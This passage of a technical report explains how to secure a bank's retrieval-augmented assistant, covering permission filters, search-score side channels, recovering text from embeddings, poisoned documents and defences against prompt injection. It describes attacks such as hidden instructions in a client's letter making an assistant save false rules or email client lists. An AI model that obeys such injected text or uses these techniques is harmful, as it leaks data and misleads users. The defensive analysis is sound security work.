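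Their second attack uses the relevance scores in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two popular systems for keyword search. A word counts for less if many documents contain it:

$$\text{idf}(t) = \log\left(1 + \frac{N - \text{df}(t) + 0.5}{\text{df}(t) + 0.5}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of documents in the index and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number containing the word $t$. Both counts include hidden documents. An employee could add one document containing only a client's name and another containing only an invented word, then search for each. In an index of 100,000 documents, a word found in one document gets a weight of 11.1, and a word found in two gets 10.6. If the client's name has the lower weight, a hidden document mentions that client.

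Earlier researchers had used this method to test for words they could guess. Espiritu and Cash extended it to autocomplete queries, which let an attacker work out unknown words letter by letter and sometimes recover the approximate text of a document.

A chat assistant that shows only its answers is much harder to attack in these ways, because both attacks need many precise queries and the second needs visible scores. Cosine similarity also depends only on the question and the chunk, so hidden documents don't affect it. But many retrieval systems combine embeddings with keyword search, where hidden documents can affect the scores, and some return scores to help developers. The bank should remove scores from everything users can see and limit how many queries each account can send. A separate index for the investigation files would prevent both attacks on them, because other employees' searches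 would never include those files.

### Separate partitions and access-aware indexes

With a separate index for each role, every search covers only chunks that the user may read, but documents shared between roles must be copied into each index. If twelve departments can all read the regulator's rules, the bank has to store twelve copies and update them all whenever a rule changes.

Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot!*, looked for designs between one shared index and one index per role. They describe the extra work in a shared index by an inflation factor,

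$$\lambda = \left\lceil \frac{\text{chunks in the index}}{\text{chunks in the index that the role may read}} \right\rceil.$$

For the officer who can read 5% of the index, λ is 20, so the search has to examine about 20 times as many candidates to keep the same recall.

The VEDA method first groups chunks by the exact set of roles that may read them. It then copies some groups into others, which speeds up searches but uses storage, or merges groups, which saves storage but mixes in chunks that some roles may not read. It repeatedly chooses the step that saves the most search time per unit of storage used, until it reaches a storage limit. A search starts with the indexes that contain only permitted chunks and goes more deeply into the mixed ones only if they might hold something closer to the question.

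With queries spread evenly over roles, VEDA was 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE, an earlier method that builds indexes for common filters, and 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee, which also partitions data by role. A simplified version ran nearly as fast and planned the partitions for a million vectors in 2 to 4 seconds, compared with 1 to 22 minutes for the full version. For users allowed to read most of the collection, a single shared index with filtering was more efficient.

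VEDA improves speed, not security. Its merged indexes still hold forbidden chunks, so each search of one depends on a correct filter.

| Design | Leakage | Recall | Speed | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in the application, after the search | A bug exposes chunks the application already holds | Poor for users who may read little | Falls as the system retrieves more candidates | One copy |
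| Filter in the database | Forbidden rows stay in the database, but timing and scores can give hints | Good if the search continues until it has enough permitted rows | Depends on the share the user may read | One copy |
| Separate partitions | No forbidden chunks to leak, unless a query goes to the wrong partition | Good | Fast, but slower if the user needs many partitions | Extra copies of shared chunks |

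The bank doesn't need a separate index for each role. It could keep the regulator's documents in one partition that everyone can search, put investigations in another, and use row-level security for the client files. Private storage for uploads is also a partition, with only one reader.

### Where permissions get lost

All three designs depend on the permissions recorded in the index, which are usually copies of permissions set elsewhere. The owner restricts access to the memo in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, and an indexing program copies the restriction along with the text.

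The restriction can disappear when the program splits the memo into chunks, because each chunk is a new record. Microsoft instructs developers to copy the permission fields onto every chunk and check that they arrived. If a chunk lacks its permission list, the people entitled to it won't see it, and somebody will probably complain. Sensitivity labels are a separate Microsoft feature, and Microsoft warns that the service doesn't filter chunks that lack them. People are unlikely to complain about seeing too much, so the bank's intake code should refuse any chunk that lacks its permission list or sensitivity label.

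Missing fields are common in real databases. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) examined a deployed system with many tenants, where more than three quarters of the rows in one heavily used table had no tenant recorded. The permission rules hid those rows from everyone. About two fifths of the links between tables led from one tenant's data to another's at least once, so a program that follows links has to recheck permissions at each step.

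Copied permissions also go out of date when the originals change. In the current preview of Microsoft's SharePoint indexer, a change to one file's own permissions reaches the index the next time the indexer runs. A change to a folder's permissions, which the files inside inherit, doesn't reach the index until someone requests a refresh. If the bank removes an employee's access to the investigation folder, the employee may still be able to find the memo through the assistant until then. The preview also ignores some SharePoint policies, and Microsoft warns that the indexer may not enforce permissions beyond the first 1,000 entries on a file.

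Group membership can be out of date as well. With AWS's *Document-level access controls* for Amazon Bedrock, the application passes the user's email address, and the service looks up the user's groups in data it crawled earlier. Someone who left the investigation team this morning may still be listed as a member in yesterday's crawl. For the most sensitive files, the assistant should check the user's access in the original system just before it uses a chunk. These checks slow the answer, but each question needs only a few.

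Other paths to the same data may skip the filter. *Day 15｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰* (大魔術熊貓工程師, 2026) demonstrates three of them on invented data. In the first, the program let the request specify which tenant's documents to search, so a user could ask for every tenant's. In the second, the program saved search results under the wording of the query alone, so an employee of one company could receive results saved from an identical search by an employee of another. In the third, the program checked permissions during searches but not when someone requested a document by its number. Such numbers appear in citations, logs and browser histories, so knowing one shouldn't be enough to open the document.

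The corrected program takes the tenant from the server's record of who has logged in. It saves each result under the combination of tenant, user and query, and checks permissions again whenever it reuses one. It also checks permissions on lookups by number, and checks every chunk once more before passing it to the model. The bank's assistant needs the same protection for saved answers, because an answer about the memo can reveal as much as the memo itself.

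Where permissions are clear, fixed rules have worked better than the language models some products use to judge who should see what. Liu and colleagues cite an AI-based role filter that scored 0.89 on F1, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple static filter.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker who gets hold of a document's embeddings can often work out its contents. A bank might protect its documents carefully but leave their embeddings in a less secure database, a backup or a supplier's cloud, because an embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers.

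*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tests whether an attacker can recover text from stolen embeddings, using a 2023 method called vec2text. One model is trained to guess a text from its embedding, and a second to correct the guess. The program embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding, and revises the text. It repeats this up to five times, stopping early if the two embeddings get no closer. The attacker needs to know which embedding model the victim used and be able to run it. For a commercial model, that means opening an account. Training the attack on OpenAI's embedding model took about 62 hours on five GPUs.

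The table shows how often the program recovered the exact text, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base (open model) | 14.8% | 11.1% |

These texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, about one sentence, and chunks in an index are usually much longer. The health-related texts were prompts, not patient records, and many may have been easy to guess because they began with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how well the method recovers names or numbers. An attacker might therefore learn that the investigation memo concerns suspected fraud without recovering the client's name, which could still be a serious leak.

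Other attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which works from a small number of leaked embeddings, and Zero2Text, which needs no training or leaked text-embedding pairs. Both still have to query the victim's embedding model.

Some proposed defences do very little. One multiplies every embedding by a secret number $c$, but an attacker can undo this by scaling each embedding to length 1, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out:

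$$\frac{c\,e}{\lVert c\,e \rVert} = \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert} \quad \text{for } c > 0.$$

Encryption that roughly preserves distances does better. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which it lowered the similarity between recovered and original text from 83 to 12 on a 100-point scale. They warn that a low score may reflect a weak attack. In another study they cite, vec2text recovered almost nothing from unprotected clinical notes because it handled medical language badly.

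The bank should therefore apply the same read permissions, encryption, backup rules and deletion dates to embeddings as to the text they came from. Deletion needs particular care, because some indexes keep embeddings after a user deletes the document.

### Geometric access control

Several recent systems build the permissions into the embeddings themselves. A trusted server rotates all the embeddings under one policy $p$ by the same secret rotation $R_p$ and sends only the results to an outside database. When a user searches, the server rotates the question in the same way. Rotation preserves similarity within a policy, and embeddings under different rotations are usually almost unrelated:

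$$(R_p q)\cdot(R_p d) = q \cdot d, \qquad (R_p q)\cdot(R_{p'} d) \approx 0.$$

Another version appends a vector of length $M$ to each embedding, using the same vector for every embedding under a policy and perpendicular vectors for different policies. If the original embeddings have length 1, two from the same policy score at least $M^2 - 1$ before normalisation, and two from different policies score at most 1. Every permitted chunk therefore ranks above every forbidden one when $M^2 > 2$.

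Nouyep and colleagues tested three published mechanisms and a combination of two of them. Searches under one policy never returned another policy's documents, and recall matched that of filtering before ranking. The mechanisms were much worse at keeping the embeddings secret. An attacker with 200 to 400 pairs of original and transformed embeddings could estimate the transformation well enough to reproduce at least eight of the ten search results. Larger embeddings gave no extra protection, because most of their variation lies along relatively few directions. Once the attacker has recovered the original embeddings, they can try to recover the text with methods such as vec2text.

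With 200 to 1,800 pairs, the attacker could also forge a query that the database would treat as coming from an authorised user. This attack requires the attacker to bypass the trusted server and query the database directly. Nouyep and colleagues also assume that the attacker gets the pairs by colluding with the database provider. That condition is demanding, but it is easier to meet if one policy covers both secret and public documents, because anyone can compute the original embedding of a public rule.

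The provider can work out which embeddings share a policy without any pairs. A standard clustering program recovered the groups almost perfectly from the transformed embeddings, but no better than chance from the originals. The provider could therefore watch one group grow and guess that the bank had opened an investigation. Ordinary metadata filtering may also show the provider which chunks share a policy, so geometric access control isn't necessarily worse here.

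Geometric access control could be a useful second barrier against filter bugs. But the server must still decide which policies apply to each user, so an outdated permission list causes the same leak as before. Nouyep and colleagues suggest that the server authenticate each query and change the secret transformations periodically, but haven't tested either measure.

### Who can write

Read permissions keep the bank's confidential information private, but the bank also needs write permissions to keep its answers accurate. Anyone who can edit the index can change "30 days" to "90 days" in a genuine rule, and anyone who can edit a source label can make an uploaded file look official. Research has concentrated on read permissions. Liu and colleagues, who group studies by what they measure, put 26 in a category for blocking unauthorised retrieval and have no category for write permissions.

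Each intake should have its own account with access to its own part of the index:

| Account | May write | May not write |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator crawler | Documents in the regulator partition that pass the authenticity checks | Anything in other partitions |
| News feed | News items | Anything under the regulator's label |
| Upload service | The uploader's private storage | The shared index |
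| Publishing service | Approved files, if the text matches the approved hash | Files without an approval |
| Answering service | Nothing | The index, labels and permissions |

The database should set each document's source label based on the account writing it and ignore any label in the request. Then someone who steals the news feed's password can plant false news but can't publish a rule in the regulator's name. If the database can grant write access only to a whole index, the bank can use a separate index for each source or put a small program in front of the database that sets the label and rejects anything the account isn't allowed to write.

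The answering service needs the strictest limit because it reads text from strangers. If it can write to the index, a hidden instruction in a client's letter could make it save a false rule there, exposing every later user to that rule. According to Microsoft, an application can query an Azure AI Search index with either a reader role or a contributor role. The answering service should have the reader role. If the bank wants to save the answering service's summaries, the answering service can submit them to the upload service like any other file.

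Crawlers can also have too much access to the systems they read. To copy permission lists from SharePoint, Microsoft's indexer needs the full control permission, which the bank can grant for all sites or only for selected ones. The bank should limit it to selected sites, because an attacker who stole a crawler account with full control everywhere could alter the original documents on any site, and the index would then copy the changes as genuine.

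Nobody can approve every news item by hand, so routine additions from approved feeds have to be automatic. A second person should approve changes to permission rules, source labels and the list of trusted hosts, and any replacement of existing regulatory text. The approval request should show the old and new text side by side so that even a one-digit change is easy to see.

The database should log every write with the account, the time, the source, and the hashes of the text before and after. The log belongs in a separate system where none of these accounts can change or delete entries. Comparing the stored chunks with the logged hashes each night would then expose direct edits, even by an administrator. The bank also needs to record which chunks went into each answer. That record can reveal the contents of restricted files, so it needs its own read permissions.

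### Poisoned text that the user may read

If the forged 90-day notice got through intake, read permissions would not keep it from the officer, because everyone at the bank may read regulatory notices. Write permissions would stop a forger without an account from adding the notice to the index directly. But if the regulator's crawler fetched it from a hijacked page and intake failed to catch it, the crawler would add it using its own account, which has permission to write to the index.

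Permission filters can make poisoning more effective. The poisoning benchmark showed that correct passages protect against planted ones, but a filter can remove the correct passages from a user's results. Suppose the forged deadline is in a consultant's guide that all staff can read, and the correct one appears mainly in memos restricted to the compliance department. A compliance officer's search returns both deadlines, but a trainee's may return only the forged one. Giving all staff access to the regulator's own documents removes most of this risk.

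Testing the assistant only from an administrator's account can miss this error. That account has access to every correct passage, so the security team may get "30 days" each time while the trainee gets "90 days". The bank should therefore run its test questions from ordinary accounts in several departments and compare the answers.

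## Using source trust in ranking, answers and actions

Besides permissions, the index stores each chunk's trust tier, which has no effect until some code acts on it.

### Ranking by similarity and trust

In RAGShield, Patil multiplies a passage's similarity to the question by a power of its source's trust:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d) \times \tau(d)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $\tau(d)$ is the trust score of document $d$, and α sets how much trust counts. At α = 0 the ranking ignores trust.

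Suppose the officer's question about the filing deadline brings up the regulator's page, with a similarity of 0.78 and a trust score of 1.0, and a planted page with 0.92 and 0.3. On similarity alone, the planted page ranks first. The regulator's page overtakes it when

$$0.78 > 0.92 \times 0.3^{\alpha}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha > \frac{\ln(0.92/0.78)}{\ln(1/0.3)} \approx 0.14.$$

A small weight on trust is therefore enough to rank the regulator's page first. At α = 1, the value in Patil's tests, it outscores the other page 0.78 to 0.28.

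The same setting can also rank correct text too low. Suppose the regulator has just changed the deadline. An outdated page on its website has a similarity of 0.60 and a trust score of 1.0, while a government auditor's new report, which gives the correct deadline, has 0.90 and 0.6. At α = 1, the outdated page scores 0.60 and the report 0.54. The report ranks first only if α is below about 0.79. Any value between 0.14 and 0.79 would put both pairs in the right order, but other questions will have different similarities and need a different range.

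No value of α can fix this in general, because a tier records who issued a text and stays at 1.0 when the text goes out of date. The program should use the effective dates from the official register to drop superseded versions before ranking.

Weighting also changes the order of passages without excluding any. If the model reads five passages, a planted page that falls from first place to second still reaches it. Reranking can't recover a page that the first search missed, so the bank should search the regulator's partition separately and add the best matches to the candidates. Patil didn't test trust-weighted ranking on its own, so the results don't show how much it contributes.

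RAGShield excludes passages whose trust score is below a minimum set for each kind of question: 0.8 for legal and medical questions, 0.6 for financial ones and 0.3 for procedural ones. A minimum of 0.8 would keep the planted page away from the model. It could also exclude the real rule until intake has compared it with other official sources, because a TLS connection alone gives it a score of at most 0.5.

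The program also has to classify the question correctly. "How long do we have to file?" is a legal question that looks procedural, and the procedural minimum of 0.3 would let the planted page in. The bank could instead have the code check the draft answer and require a source with a trust score of at least 0.8 if the draft contains a deadline.

### Taint labels and why they spread

When several chunks share a prompt, the model can blend them, and nobody can reliably work out afterwards which chunk shaped which sentence. Patil therefore gives the whole context a taint label, which marks it as no more trusted than its least trusted part:

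$$\text{trust}(C) \le \min_i \text{trust}(c_i),$$

where $C$ is the context and $c_i$ are its chunks. The label passes from document to chunk, from chunk to prompt and from prompt to answer, and no step can raise it. If the prompt contains four chunks from the Federal Register and one from a client's letter, the answer gets the letter's label, even if the letter contributed nothing.

Confidentiality labels combine in a similar way. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), one version of the label lists a document's authorised readers, and the label on a text made from several documents lists only the readers authorised for all of them. If the assistant summarises the investigation memo together with a client file, only people authorised to read both may read the summary.

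The difficulty with taint labels is that they soon cover almost everything. If a share $u$ of retrieved chunks has low trust, and chunks are independent of each other, the share of answers with a low-trust label is

$$1 - (1-u)^k.$$

With 20% low-trust chunks, this comes to 67% of answers when the model reads five chunks and 89% when it reads ten. The share rises in a conversation, because a follow-up question that includes an earlier answer inherits that answer's label. RAGShield attaches a trust warning to any answer that draws on a low-trust source. If two thirds of answers had this warning, officers would probably stop noticing it.

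Researchers call this over-marking label creep. *Sightline* (2026) tries to reduce it by estimating which inputs influenced an agent's next step and dropping the labels of the others. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks against agents that use tools, it removed 50% of the unnecessary labels from a small agent built on Qwen3-8B. It kept the labels on almost all the real attacks, but missed an input's influence in 3.9% of episodes.

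A simpler option is to keep low-trust text out of the prompt. The system can write one answer from official sources alone and another from everything else, and show both. It can then label the first as official without caveats, and a warning on the second remains informative.

### One answer per passage

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) goes a step further and separates the passages completely. Its method, RobustRAG, by default asks the model the question once for each passage, and the model answers from that passage alone or replies that it doesn't know. In one version, a program extracts keywords from the answers and keeps those that appear in at least three answers or a fifth of them, whichever is fewer. The model then answers the question from these keywords without seeing any passage.

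Suppose six of the ten retrieved passages mention the filing period. Five say "30 days", and a planted one says "90 days". Because "90 days" appears in only one of the six answers, less than a fifth, it doesn't reach the final prompt.

Xiang and colleagues can prove limits on attacks that nobody has tried, because a planted passage can change only the answer generated from it. In a multiple-choice test, the program takes a simple vote, and the winner is safe if its lead among the untouched passages exceeds the number of planted ones. When the final answer is generated from keywords, the researchers work out which keywords an attacker could add or remove, generate an answer for every combination, and keep the worst. A question counts as certified if even that answer is correct.

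The table gives results for Mistral-7B and Llama 2, with certificates that hold for any content in one of ten passages.

| Task | Correct without an attack | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice on recent news | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Short answers on recent news | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Short answers on Natural Questions | 53–62% | 26–36% |

Accuracy without an attack was mostly close to that of an ordinary system. Actual attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 100% without the defence. The defence made each question take 1.16 to 3.65 times as long.

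A certificate can be computed only for test questions, because the calculation requires clean passages and the correct answer. The bank could use the method to find out how many of its known deadlines the system would still report correctly if an attacker planted one passage, but not to tell whether a live answer on an officer's screen is safe.

### How much poison a vote can absorb

RobustRAG works only when the useful genuine passages outnumber the planted ones. Certified accuracy drops to zero when five of ten passages are planted, and in practice far fewer can be enough, because passages that don't contain an answer don't count towards the result. If a regulator states a deadline once and a forger plants one page with a different deadline, both "30 days" and "90 days" pass the keyword threshold. The model then has to choose between the two phrases with no record of where either came from.

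Some newer methods need more than a simple majority. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, form every possible subset of $n$ passages from the $K$ retrieved, and answer from the subset at the centre of the tightest group containing more than half of them. If ε passages are planted, the clean subsets must be in the majority:

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}.$$

With ten passages taken in pairs, two planted passages leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, which is enough to meet the condition. Three planted passages leave only 21 clean pairs, which is too few. With groups of three, even two planted passages break the condition.

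Tan and colleagues report a 1% attack success rate and 71% accuracy on MS MARCO when 20% of the retrieved passages are planted. Their proof limits how far planted text can move the embedding that the system answers from. This guarantee is weak for deadlines because changing one number in a passage hardly moves its embedding, so the system could still answer with a planted "90 days" even if the proof holds.

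*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how each passage changes the internal state of a separate model, and discards passages that differ from the majority. Its proof requires an honest majority and a clear separation between true and false passages in that internal state, though the paper states that not every false document will meet the separation condition.

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built *TriShieldRAG*, which screens documents at intake, reranks the retrieved ones by trust, and has three companies' models answer the question. They expected the last two stages to recover the right answer whenever planted passages were a minority of those retrieved. On one collection, those stages failed once planted passages made up 21% of the retrieved text, and the limits on two others were 25% and 56%. The full system cut the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG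 documents from 79% to 1%. When an attacker adapted the documents to pass the intake screen, 62% of attacks succeeded, compared with 56% with no defence.

The three models failed together because they all read the same passages. Their agreement reached 0.96, out of a maximum of 1, while attacks succeeded nearly 99% of the time. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that independence comes from answering from isolated passages rather than from using different companies' models.

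The number of planted passages also helps explain why published results for RobustRAG conflict. On one question set in *ShieldRAG* (2026), attacks that mixed several methods succeeded against RobustRAG 22% of the time at the lowest level of poisoning and 84% at the highest. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which introduced a rival defence, measured attack success rates of 73% to 80% when attackers tried to evade detection. Patil's 0.5% came from testing a simplified copy of RobustRAG against weak attacks. Liu and colleagues find that such figures rarely carry over from one setting to another.

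A defence can also cause errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without each defence. Some defences blocked attacks in some cases but made the system give the attacker's answer in others where the undefended system had not. An overall success rate hides these new errors because it reflects only the net result.

Voting also handles syndicated news poorly, because it counts each copy of a report separately. GuardRAG instead removes groups of passages that look coordinated, but *GuardRAG* (2026) acknowledges that this may also remove genuine documents that resemble each other. It could discard five accurate copies of an agency's report. The pipeline therefore has to group copies by origin before either method runs.

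### Letting trust influence the vote

RobustRAG gives the regulator's page and an anonymous upload one vote each. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also uses the passages' ranking. It answers the question from each passage separately, has a second model check every pair of answers for contradictions, and finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked passages. The answering model then reads those passages in full, which avoids losing information by reducing them to keywords.

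The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages. In the attack tests, one of the ten contained an injected instruction. The news columns give accuracy in percent, and another model scored the biographies from 0 to 100.

| System | News, no attack | News, top passage attacked | News, last passage attacked | Biographies, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81 |
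| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80 |

Shen and colleagues prove that their method almost always excludes malicious passages when many passages are retrieved and at most a fifth are corrupt, provided the contradiction checker is accurate enough. With a perfect checker, the limit rises to just under half.

The bank could rank passages by trust tier to favor the regulator, but the ranking would matter only when equal numbers of passages support each answer. Three planted uploads that agree on 90 days outnumber the rule and the regulator's guidance, so the system would choose the planted answer. Three old copies of the rule would likewise beat one new version.

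Weighted voting reduces this problem without removing it. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, describe RA-RAG, which obtains one answer $\hat{y}_i$ from each source and chooses the answer with the most weight behind it:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_u \sum_i v_i \, \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = u),$$

where $v_i$ is the weight of source $i$ and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if that source gave answer $u$ and 0 otherwise. A source that supplies fifty documents still gets a single vote.

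RA-RAG estimates the weights by cross-checking the sources. It starts with equal weights, finds the winning answers to a set of test questions, measures how often each source agreed with them, adjusts the weights and repeats. A source with estimated reliability $\hat{w}_i$ gets the weight $v_i = N\hat{w}_i - 1$, where $N$ is the number of sources. In one example with six sources, two said a television series returned in November 2018, and one gave the correct date, November 2017. A plain vote chose 2018. The estimated reliabilities were 0.26 and 0.32 for the first two sources and 0.89 for the third, so the weighted vote chose 2017 by 4.34 to 1.48.

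This suits news, where many outlets cover the same events and build up a record. Hwang and colleagues note that it is harder to apply to specialised subjects, where there is little to cross-check, and that a hacked account keeps its good reputation until the next update. An attacker could also publish accurate news for months and then one false story.

Using the trust tiers as weights fails if the attacker can create enough sources. Four planted public comments with a score of 0.3 each add up to 1.2, which outweighs the regulator's 1.0. Comments can't amend a rule, however many there are, so they should get no weight. For questions about regulation, the bank should answer from the rule in force whenever the search finds it, and show any disagreement from other sources separately. Weighted voting is more useful for questions that no official document settles, such as what happened at a company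 yesterday.

### Keeping raw text away from the model that answers

In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) told a model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious text. The attack success rate fell only from 34% to 24%, and the model had often identified the contradiction in its written reasoning before giving the false answer.

Their own system therefore keeps the documents away from the model that writes the answer. An extractor reads each document and reduces it to short claims, such as "Coltsfoot supports sleep", with a note of the source. An auditor, which sees only the claims, scores the risk of each one:

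$$R(c) = I(c) \times (1 - S(c)),$$

where $I(c)$ is how much the answer changes if the claim is removed, and $S(c)$ is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree. The auditor rejects claims above 0.65. A further check decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.

Across five question sets, attacks on the system succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 14.3% for RobustRAG and 27.5% with no defence. But the system answered only 60% of questions when there was no attack. It answered about 49% of all questions correctly, slightly below the undefended system's 53%. The undefended system got the other 47% wrong without any warning, so the bank may prefer the refusals.

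The risk formula would work badly for an obscure deadline. If the rule is the only document that states the period, its claim is uncorroborated and strongly affects the answer, so the auditor would probably reject it. Yet planted documents that supported each other passed the audit in 70.3% of tests. The bank could exempt claims made in verified regulatory documents, because their authority doesn't depend on corroboration.

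### Stopping documents from choosing actions

An assistant that can send email or change the filing calendar can do damage before anyone reads its answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a growing group of defences that treat this as an information-flow problem. They examine where data came from and whether it may influence a sensitive action, as well as its content.

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, separates planning from reading. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model receives the user's request but no retrieved text, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values, such as a name or a date, but can't change the steps. An interpreter runs the program and records each value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks those records and allows or denies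 the call.

Suppose the officer asks the assistant to find the filing deadline and put it in the calendar. A hidden instruction in a client's letter can't add a step that emails the client list to a stranger, because the planner wrote the steps without access to the letter. The letter can still supply a wrong deadline of "90 days". The bank can block that with a policy that allows a calendar entry only if the date comes from a verified regulatory document in force. The policy requires no judgement about whether 90 days is plausible, but it depends on intake having labelled the source correctly. It also gives no protection when the officer reads "90 days" on the screen and acts on it, because no tool call takes place.

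This separation makes some tasks impossible. If the officer says "Deal with the requests in this letter", the planner can't write the steps without knowing what the letter asks for. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES to handle more of these tasks. It hides a piece of text from the planner only if reading it would lower the whole conversation's trust level or restrict who may read it. When the planner needs something from hidden text, a quarantined model can return it in a fixed form, such as yes or no. An attacker might change a yes to a no, but can't pass the planner a new instruction.

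With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. With the policy checks switched off, it let practical attacks through, as did the other planners in the study, so the protection comes from enforcement and not from the hiding alone. Three figures describe the effect on completed tasks:

- With enforcement on and GPT-4o as the model, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same enforcement.
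- With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, the advantage was 16%, and the result approached that of a human choosing the steps.
- With enforcement off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3% compared with the basic planner.

None of these figures compares a protected FIDES with an unprotected assistant, so they don't show the bank the full loss in performance from adding protection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss on the same benchmark as comparatively modest and says it should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

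Asking the officer to approve every action is a poor substitute. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without looking. The bank should have code decide routine cases and ask the officer only about actions that are both consequential and hard to undo, such as submitting a report.

### What a citation should show

A good citation can help the officer catch an error that the automatic checks missed. A bare link is not enough, because the officer would have to open a long document and work out its status.

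| What to show | Example | What the officer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source, from the intake record | Federal Register, final rule | Whether this document can set the deadline |
| Dates | In force since 1 March, last checked today | Whether it applies to this filing |
| Verification status | Publisher's signature valid | Whether the text is the publisher's |
| The passage itself | The sentence with the deadline | Whether the answer matches it |

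The displayed status should specify which check the source passed, because a signed proposal that never became law could also be labeled "verified". For news, it should show the number of separate origins rather than the number of articles.

The program has to fill in these fields from stored metadata. If the model writes the citations, a retrieved document can tamper with them, as the EchoLeak email did. Code can also confirm that every number in the answer appears in the quoted passage. This check catches a model misreading "30" as "90", but not an error in the passage itself.

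RAGShield's citations include the source, its trust tier, the attestation status and the document's hash. The hash means nothing to an officer, but an auditor could use it months later to find the exact text behind an answer.

All of this helps only if officers look at it. The experiments on RAGShield and the voting systems scored answers, not whether readers checked the sources, so they give no evidence that the officer is a safeguard. The bank can measure this itself by logging how often officers open a source before acting on a deadline. It can also run exercises in which the answer gives "90 days" but the quoted rule gives "30 days", and count how many officers notice. If few do, the assistant could show the sentence from the rule in place of the number, so that officers have to read the deadline there.

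## Correcting and removing documents

A document can pass every check at intake and still lead to a wrong answer a year later. Regulators amend, postpone and withdraw rules, and newspapers correct or retract articles. The stored copy keeps its valid signature and official label after these changes.

Suppose the bank's regulator publishes a final rule in January 2026 that extends the filing period from 30 days to 45, starting on 1 March. The crawler collects the signed PDF on 12 January. On 20 February the regulator postpones the change to 1 June, but the crawler doesn't collect the notice of postponement until 5 March. On 3 March an officer asks how long the bank has to report a transaction from that morning. The assistant answers "45 days" and cites the authentic final rule. If the officer uses the whole period, the report will be 15 days late.

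### Dates and versions

To avoid this, the index needs an effective date, an end date, a date of ingestion and a link to the replacement for every version of a rule. The date of ingestion matters because the bank may later have to establish what its index contained when it gave an answer. When a correction arrives, the bank should close the old record and add a new one, without overwriting anything. After 5 March, the index would hold these records:

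| Deadline | In force | Current in the bank's index | Replaced because of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 January 2020 to 28 February 2026 | 12 January to 4 March 2026 | Postponement notice |
| 45 days | From 1 March 2026 | 12 January to 4 March 2026 | Postponement notice |
| 30 days | 1 January 2020 to 31 May 2026 | From 5 March 2026 | |
| 45 days | From 1 June 2026 | From 5 March 2026 | |

A question about the rule on date $t$, answered from what the bank knew on date $u$, should search only the records with

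$$s \le t \le e \quad \text{and} \quad a \le u \le b,$$

where $s$ and $e$ are the first and last days in force, and $a$ and $b$ are the first and last days on which the record was current in the index. An empty end date counts as a day in the distant future.

On 15 June the officer asks for the current deadline. Both $t$ and $u$ are 15 June, which selects the last row, so the answer is 45 days. The officer then asks what the deadline was for the transaction of 3 March. Now $t$ is 3 March and $u$ is still 15 June, which selects the third row, so the answer is 30 days. An auditor who wants to know why the bank filed late sets both dates to 3 March and finds the second row, which contains the incorrect 45-day deadline that misled the officer.

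The program has to apply this filter before the search, and it needs the date the officer means. If an officer asks in June, "How long do we have?" about a transaction in May, either rule could apply. Some new rules cover earlier transactions and others don't, so the program should prompt the officer for the transaction date and show any sentence in the rule that describes the changeover.

A rule seldom states when it will end, so the end date usually stays empty until a later document supplies it. The system should fill that field only from the official register, so that a forged withdrawal notice can't change it. An amendment may change only one paragraph, so the system should store dates for each section rather than for the whole document. In the example, the index was wrong about the postponement for 13 days. Comparing the index with the register every night would have cut that to about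 one day.

### Corrections and retractions in the news

News has no official register, and publishers correct it in several ways. An outlet may change an article at the same URL, publish a separate correction, or take the page down. A crawler that fetches each article once will miss all three. The pipeline should refetch recent articles for some weeks, compare hashes, and match any correction to the original by the agency's item number or the URL.

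The correction then has to reach every copy. If an agency withdraws its report that the filing period has changed, the pipeline should mark every article based on it, including those on sites that never publish a correction. It should accept the withdrawal only over the channel that delivered the report, because an attacker might want to retract a true story. A missing page is weaker evidence than a retraction, since outlets also move and delete accurate articles. When a page is missing, the pipeline should stop relying on the article and ask a person to check.

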